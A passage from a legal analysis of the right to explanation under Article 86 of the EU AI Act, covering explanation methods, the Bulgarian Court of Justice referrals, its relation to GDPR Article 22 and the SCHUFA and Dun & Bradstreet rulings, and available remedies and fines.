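Article 13 requires providers to supply some of the missing information. They must make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) explains that the instructions for use must describe, where applicable, the technical characteristics relevant to explaining the output and the information needed to interpret it. A deployer that receives such instructions cannot easily claim ignorance.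 But the instructions describe the system in general, and Article 13 does not expressly oblige the provider to answer questions about an individual traveller or applicant.

Demková would close this gap by reading the duties of providers and deployers together. Deployers would have to obtain enough information about the system, and could ask the developer whether its use might have led to discrimination. For public authorities, Demková adds the duty to give reasons and the duty of care in EU administrative law. These would require the officer to consult Frontex, the EU border agency, which Demková names as the provider. The argument is convincing for authorities, because they must already base decisions on adequate information. A private employer has no equivalent duty to give reasons, so it would do better to secure a right to case-specific answers in its contract with the software company.

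### Whether technical methods can show that a decision was wrong

The second letter says that the applicant's score was low "mainly because" of two missing requirements. With a complex model, the employer may need another program to identify the main reasons for a score. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change in the input that would have changed the result, such as three more years of experience. LIME fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around a single case. SHAP divides a score into contributions from each feature. Anchors searches for a few features that are almost always enough to produce the same result in similar cases.

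*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) examines whether counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors can show that a particular decision was wrong by the decision-maker's own standards. Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would have raised an applicant's chances. This looks absurd, and the researchers prove that, under certain conditions, an explanation that conflicts with a sound intuition does reveal an error in the model. But the error may lie anywhere near the applicant's data, so the bank may still have been right to reject this applicant. The researchers reach similar results for counterfactuals and Anchors. Since most models make errors somewhere, showing that an error exists nearby is weak evidence for reversing a decision.

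Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that are stronger:

- **Incorrect data.** The person shows that the system used a wrong value and that the correct one would change the result.
- **Overruling evidence.** The person supplies relevant information that the model never considered, such as drafts that rebut an accusation of cheating.
- **Conflicting models.** Other models, built in the same way and equally well supported, reach different decisions about the same person.

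The last kind comes with a simple calculation. Suppose 70 of 100 equally good models reject an applicant and 30 accept. If rejection is correct, 30% of the models are wrong, and if acceptance is correct, 70% are. If there is no reason to prefer the employer's model to the others, the chance that it got this applicant wrong is therefore at least about 30%. This assumes that the applicant's data is accurate.

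Article 86 helps most when the data is incorrect, because the important facts about the applicant are main elements of the decision. It does not require the employer to train 99 more models or to reconsider the case because of new evidence.

Counterfactuals are more useful against discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, ask only whether the information is enough to trigger a review. It is enough if it shows that an applicant would have got an interview had they been white, with everything else unchanged.

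Getting the right counterfactual is difficult. One more year of experience might also have secured the interview, and an employer that wants to avoid trouble will mention that one. Huang and Grote add that changing only race or only gender may make no difference even when changing both does, so the number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of characteristics. Ten protected characteristics, with just one alternative value each, give 1,023 combinations. Huang and Grote also assume that the decision is fully automated. If a recruiter makes the final decision, a counterfactual about the score does not show what the recruiter would have done.

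SHAP can also obscure discrimination because, as *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns, it spreads the credit between a protected characteristic and features correlated with it. For example, part of the effect of being a mother might appear as the effect of an employment gap.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) objects more generally that anyone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation built by a different system, not the model itself. Changing the input and rerunning the model avoids this problem. The audit in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) alters the features that stand in for protected characteristics, because the size of the features' contributions failed to identify the hiring decisions that had changed.

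Huang and Grote would let people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) proposes a similar right, without requiring companies to disclose the model's inner workings. Article 86 grants explanations but not access to the model, so either proposal would probably need new legislation or a willing deployer.

Even a correct counterfactual can mislead. Günther and colleagues describe a 32-year-old borrower whom a bank tells to raise their account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. The borrower saves for two years and applies again, but if the bank uses a complex model, the advice may no longer hold because the borrower is now 34 or earns more. The researchers propose "explanation cards" that state which changes would leave the advice valid. Providers could supply the cards under Article 13, and deployers could use them to write their explanations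 under Article 86.

### The Bulgarian cases

The Court of Justice has not yet settled any of these questions, although the Sofia District Court has sent it at least three requests that could have raised them. The first, C-806/24, came from a dispute between the phone company Yettel and a customer over unpaid bills. According to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025), the customer argued that Article 86 applied to the automatic calculation of fees. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) lists 17 questions, including whether customers may learn which algorithm and parameters produced their invoices and whether a court may demand the source code.

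It is unclear whether C-806/24 has ended, or how. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, described it as still awaiting a decision in May 2026, but the same national court had made a second request in a case between the same parties in July 2025, which might suggest that the first had failed. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026) records that the Court of Justice declared the second request manifestly inadmissible on 18 December 2025, for lack of sufficient information. A national court has to explain why it needs an answer and how the EU rules relate to the national law in the case.

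The third request, C-245/25, concerns a dispute between two insurers. An expert prepared a report with software that, according to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on 'high-risk AI' reach top EU court* (2026), simulates a road accident from data the expert enters. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* sets out ten questions and lists the case as pending. The Bulgarian court asks whether the software is high-risk, whether the expert must account for every calculation, and whether the expert's own check of the result satisfies the right to an explanation. Such a check should not be enough under the wording of Article 86, because telling someone that an expert verified a result does not explain it.

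Smith argued in May that neither C-806/24 nor C-245/25 could yet succeed on Article 86, and that both had problems beyond timing. The facts of both cases fit the article poorly. C-806/24 concerns phone billing, which is not an Annex III use, and software that only applies a tariff may not be an AI system. In C-245/25, the insurance case, the relevant part of Annex III covers systems that a judicial authority uses, or that others use on its behalf, to research and interpret facts and law. According to EU Law Radar, a literal reading excludes the expert's software, though the words "on their behalf" leave some room for argument. The Court could therefore decide the case solely by classifying the software, without ruling on what an explanation must contain.

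## How Article 86 fits with GDPR Article 22, and what remedies follow

The Court of Justice has ruled twice on a GDPR right that resembles the one in Article 86. Those rulings matter for the AI Act because, under Article 86(3), the Article 86 right applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide it. The GDPR also lets some people contest a decision, which Article 86 does not.

### Solely automated decisions under the GDPR

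Article 22(1) of the GDPR covers a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Loredan, in the dissertation *The Legal Architecture of Explainability-by-Design*, takes "based solely" to mean that no human was meaningfully involved. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, human involvement likewise counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision, so a clerk who confirms every result on the screen would not be enough.

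The article is worded as a right, but in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) the CJEU (2023), as the Court of Justice is often abbreviated, read it as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. A controller, the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how to process personal data, may take such a decision only if:

- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards; or
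- the person has explicitly consented.

Even then, the person must at least be able to have a human intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. Under Article 15(1)(h), they can also ask the controller for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the expected consequences.

### When a score counts as the decision

The *SCHUFA* case began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her credit score and outlined its scoring method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

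The CJEU held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score, if the lender "draws strongly" on that score. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was low. The CJEU wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to give an explanation, and the lender generally could not give one because it lacks the information. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duties under Article 22 therefore fall on the agency as well as the lender.

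The Court did not decide whether SCHUFA's scoring was lawful, which depended on a German provision whose compatibility with EU law the referring court doubted. It also did not define "draws strongly", and a commentary on Mondaq, a legal news site, raises the question of what the phrase means in practice. Verfassungsblog (2023) observes that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks behave. An agency's duties may therefore vary from client to client, and the person asking for an explanation has little way of knowing how a particular lender uses the agency's scores.

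### What the controller must explain

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025) concerns what the explanation must contain. A phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, had judged her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

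The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let her understand which of her data the agency used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation would be enough. The agency must explain the system even if it is complex. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, so it has the weakness Huang and Grote describe, which is that the agency can choose a harmless one.

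A controller cannot refuse to explain merely by invoking trade secrets. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The customer may never see part of the calculation, but the authority or court can still check it.

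BEUC argues that this ruling should shape Article 86 too, since both laws require something "meaningful" and both aim to help people exercise other rights. The argument is convincing on how clear an explanation has to be, but the required content is less likely to be identical. Article 86 covers the main elements of the whole decision, including a human's reasons, while the GDPR right concerns the automated processing. Article 86 does not mention trade secrets, so a court would probably adopt the solution from *Dun & Bradstreet*.

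### The proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025, the Commission proposed to amend Article 22 as part of a separate "Digital Omnibus" on data law. At present, a bank that relies on the contract exception must show that automation is necessary, which is difficult if a loan officer could have made the decision. The proposal would let the bank use the exception even then.

The amendment is not law, and Article 22 applies unchanged until the EU institutions finish negotiating. According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, the Council's first compromise text appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October in a press release, *Digital rulebook* (2026), but it is unclear whether that position still leaves Article 22 as it is. In *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German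 news report, KIberblick expects Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027, after which the institutions have to negotiate.

### Two readings of Article 86(3)

On one reading, Article 86 covers only the few cases that the GDPR does not. AlgoSoc wrote in 2024 that the wide interpretation of "decision" in *SCHUFA* already gives people a fairly broad right to an explanation, so the AI Act arguably adds little. BEUC calls the two rights complementary, but states in a footnote that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR right to an explanation does.

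The other reading is that Article 86 complements the GDPR. *Déjà vu* (2025), a journal article comparing the two provisions, reaches this conclusion despite their apparent similarities.

These positions are closer than they look. AlgoSoc also thinks Article 86 may fill a considerable gap, because it covers decisions in which AI only advises a human. One of its examples is a public body whose algorithm selects people for officials to investigate for fraud. Another is a system that manages workers using data that is no longer personal and so falls outside the GDPR.

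The main disagreement is over cases where the GDPR right does apply. BEUC's footnote suggests that Article 86 then does not apply at all, but the words "only to the extent" suggest that it still covers whatever the GDPR explanation leaves out. Suppose a bank's software automatically refuses a loan because the bank raised its minimum score after nearly reaching its lending limit for the month. The bank could argue that the GDPR requires it to explain only how it used the applicant's data. But the lending limit is still a main element of the decision, so the applicant should be able to learn about it under Article 86. This reading fits the wording better and adds little work for the bank, which can answer both requests in one letter.

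### One loan refusal in three versions

For consumer loans, a third law, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, required member states to apply their implementing laws from 20 November 2026. Its Article 18 applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, which is much wider than the "solely" in GDPR Article 22. The consumer can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their own view and request a review of the assessment and the decision. The directive does not cover mortgages. Borrowers rely on the national law that implements it, so they may lack these rights if their country is late.

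Suppose a bank uses its own AI system to score an applicant for a €10,000 car loan and then refuses the loan. The bank is both controller and deployer. Assume that Article 86 already applies and that the country has implemented the credit directive.

| Who decides | Which law gives an explanation from the bank | Can the applicant contest? |
|---|---|---|
| The score | GDPR and credit directive | Yes, under both |
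| An officer who usually follows the score | Credit directive, plus the GDPR if the officer's role is a formality | Yes, under the credit directive, and perhaps the GDPR |
| An officer who decides independently | Credit directive | Yes, but only under the credit directive |

In all three versions, Article 86 covers at most what the other laws leave out. In the third version, if the credit directive did not apply, for example because the loan was for a business, the applicant would rely mainly on Article 86 for an explanation and would have no right under these laws to contest the refusal.

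If a bank's software refuses every applicant who scores below 600 points and nobody looks at the file, the decision is solely automated, so the bank needs one of the three exceptions in Article 22. If none applies, the refusal is unlawful no matter how well the bank explains it.

**The officer usually follows the score.** The result depends on whether the officer's involvement is meaningful. The bank might point out that its officers can disagree with the score, and the applicant might reply that they almost never do. A high rate of agreement does not settle the question. Suppose 900 of 1,000 applicants score above the cut-off and 100 score below it. The officers approve all 900 and refuse 60 of the 100. They agree with the software in 96% of cases, yet 40% of low-scoring applicants still get a loan. In *SCHUFA*, a low score almost always led to a refusal, so the relevant figure is the 60%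 refusal rate among low-scoring applicants. If that rate were 98%, and officers spent a minute on each file, a court would probably treat the refusals as automated.

The reasoning in *SCHUFA* arguably extends to a bank that calculates the score itself. The Court's broad concept of a decision does not depend on who owns the software, and it would be odd if a bank could escape Article 22 by moving its scoring in-house. But the bank could point out that the ruling is limited to scores that one company sends to another, and that the gap that worried the Court does not arise when the scoring is in-house.

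**The officer decides independently.** The officer reads the whole file, treats the score as one factor among several and often disagrees with it, so Article 22 does not apply. The applicant can still use the general right of access in Article 15 to obtain their personal data, which should include the score, and can have wrong data corrected. But the GDPR does not clearly entitle them to an explanation of how the software reached the score.

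The applicant is in a worse position if a credit agency produces the score and the officer gives it little weight. The agency's score is then probably not a decision under *SCHUFA*. The bank may not be the deployer of the agency's system, so it may not have to explain anything under Article 86 either. A consumer can still turn to the bank under the credit directive, but that directive does not cover a tenant whom a landlord rejects in the same way.

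### What a person loses when a human decides

These examples support the argument that better compliance with the human oversight duty in Article 26 may leave affected people with fewer rights. If an organisation takes oversight seriously, its decisions are no longer solely automated. The affected person may then keep a right to an explanation under Article 86 but lose the GDPR right to contest the decision.

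For consumer loans, the argument largely fails, because the credit directive provides for a review regardless of how much the loan officer contributed to the decision. The argument is much stronger for job applicants, who have no general equivalent. An applicant whom the software rejects automatically can demand human review and contest the outcome. If a careful recruiter rejects the same applicant after reading the CV and the score, the employer may have to explain the rejection but does not have to reconsider it.

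The recruiter's involvement gives the applicant only part of what Article 22 is meant to secure. A human has considered the case, as the employer could point out, but the recruiter decided before hearing from the applicant. If the explanation then shows that the recruiter misread a certificate, Article 86 gives the applicant no right to have the mistake corrected. The applicant would have to rely on the GDPR's right to correct inaccurate data, on discrimination law or on the employer's goodwill.

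The argument also assumes, wrongly, that oversight under Article 26 always amounts to human involvement under Article 22. Outside remote biometric identification, the AI Act does not expressly require anyone to confirm each output. A bank could assign a well-trained overseer who monitors the system's results every day and can stop it at any time, while the software refuses individual applicants on its own. The overseer might meet all four conditions in Article 26(2), but each refusal would still be solely automated.

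Token oversight does not help the bank either. If its officers lack the time or authority to disagree with the AI system's output, the bank probably breaches Article 26(2) and remains subject to Article 22. A bank that tells a data protection authority that its officers decide independently should therefore have evidence of their authority, their workload and the cases in which they disagreed. The applicant can use a lack of such evidence against the bank.

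### Complaints, compensation and collective actions

Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. The complainant does not have to be the affected person, so a trade union could complain about an employer's screening software. But the authority only has to take the complaint "into account" in its surveillance work and handle it under its own procedures. Article 85 does not entitle the complainant to a decision or to an order requiring the deployer to provide an explanation.

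BEUC recommends that consumers first request an explanation under Article 86, then complain under Article 85 if the answer suggests a breach. This should produce better complaints. It doesn't help much when the deployer refuses to answer, although the consumer could complain about the refusal itself.

The GDPR gives complainants a stronger position than the AI Act does. A data protection authority has to investigate a complaint to an appropriate extent and inform the person of the outcome. In *SCHUFA*, the CJEU confirmed that courts can fully review the authority's decision. The person can also sue the controller directly and claim compensation, including for non-material damage such as distress. They must prove actual damage, because the Court has held that an infringement alone is not enough. The AI Act contains no right to compensation, so a person harmed by poor oversight has to claim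 under other law.

Collective actions can help where individual losses are small. Article 110 adds the AI Act to the laws covered by the EU directive on representative actions, which lets approved bodies such as consumer organisations ask courts to stop infringements and award redress. A consumer organisation could sue a bank that systematically refuses to explain its decisions. The directive protects consumers against traders, so it probably does not help job applicants, and it does not cover asylum seekers or most people who claim public benefits.

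### Fines

Article 99(4) of the AI Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended text lists the obligations of deployers under Article 26 but does not mention Article 86. A bank therefore risks this fine if it fails to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system, as Article 26(11) requires, but not if it tells them and then refuses to explain its decision.

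Deployers can still face penalties for breaching Article 86. Article 99(1) requires member states to lay down penalties for "any infringement of this Regulation by operators", and deployers are operators. National law can provide for fines, warnings or non-monetary measures, as long as they are effective, proportionate and dissuasive. The Act sets no common amount for Article 86, so the fine for refusing an explanation could be much higher in one country than in another.

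Under the GDPR, violating the rights in Articles 15 or 22 can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a bank with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum is €40 million under the GDPR and €30 million for breaching Article 26 of the AI Act. If the bank refuses to explain an automated decision, it risks a fine of up to €40 million. If an officer took the decision and only Article 86 applies, national law sets the maximum. The affected person therefore usually gains when the GDPR displaces Article 86.

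Maximum fines are much lower for small companies, because the AI Act caps them at the lower of the two amounts. An employer with a turnover of €10 million could pay at most €300,000 for breaching Article 26. Each member state also decides how far authorities can fine public bodies, so a benefits office with poor oversight may not face a fine.

### Doubts about explanations as a remedy

Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, doubts that approximations such as LIME are reliable enough to identify or overturn unfair decisions. Douglas would limit fully automated decisions to models simple enough to interpret, and would stop automating predictions that depend on people's own choices, such as whether a borrower will repay a car loan.

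The criticism is fair when the dispute is about the model, but it matters less when the bank has used the wrong data. The counterfactual explanations that *Dun & Bradstreet* allows also avoid the problem if the bank produces them by rerunning the actual model.

Delay is a more practical problem. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not given the phone customer enough information, in a ruling that became final. The authority enforcing the ruling then decided that the company had done enough, although it had provided nothing new. The customer was still in court over a €10 contract when the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025. AlgoSoc suggests that some people may do better to ask a national court for the system's technical documentation, logs and instructions for use. These could be stronger evidence than a letter from the deployer, but getting them requires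 a lawsuit, whereas a request under Article 86 does not.
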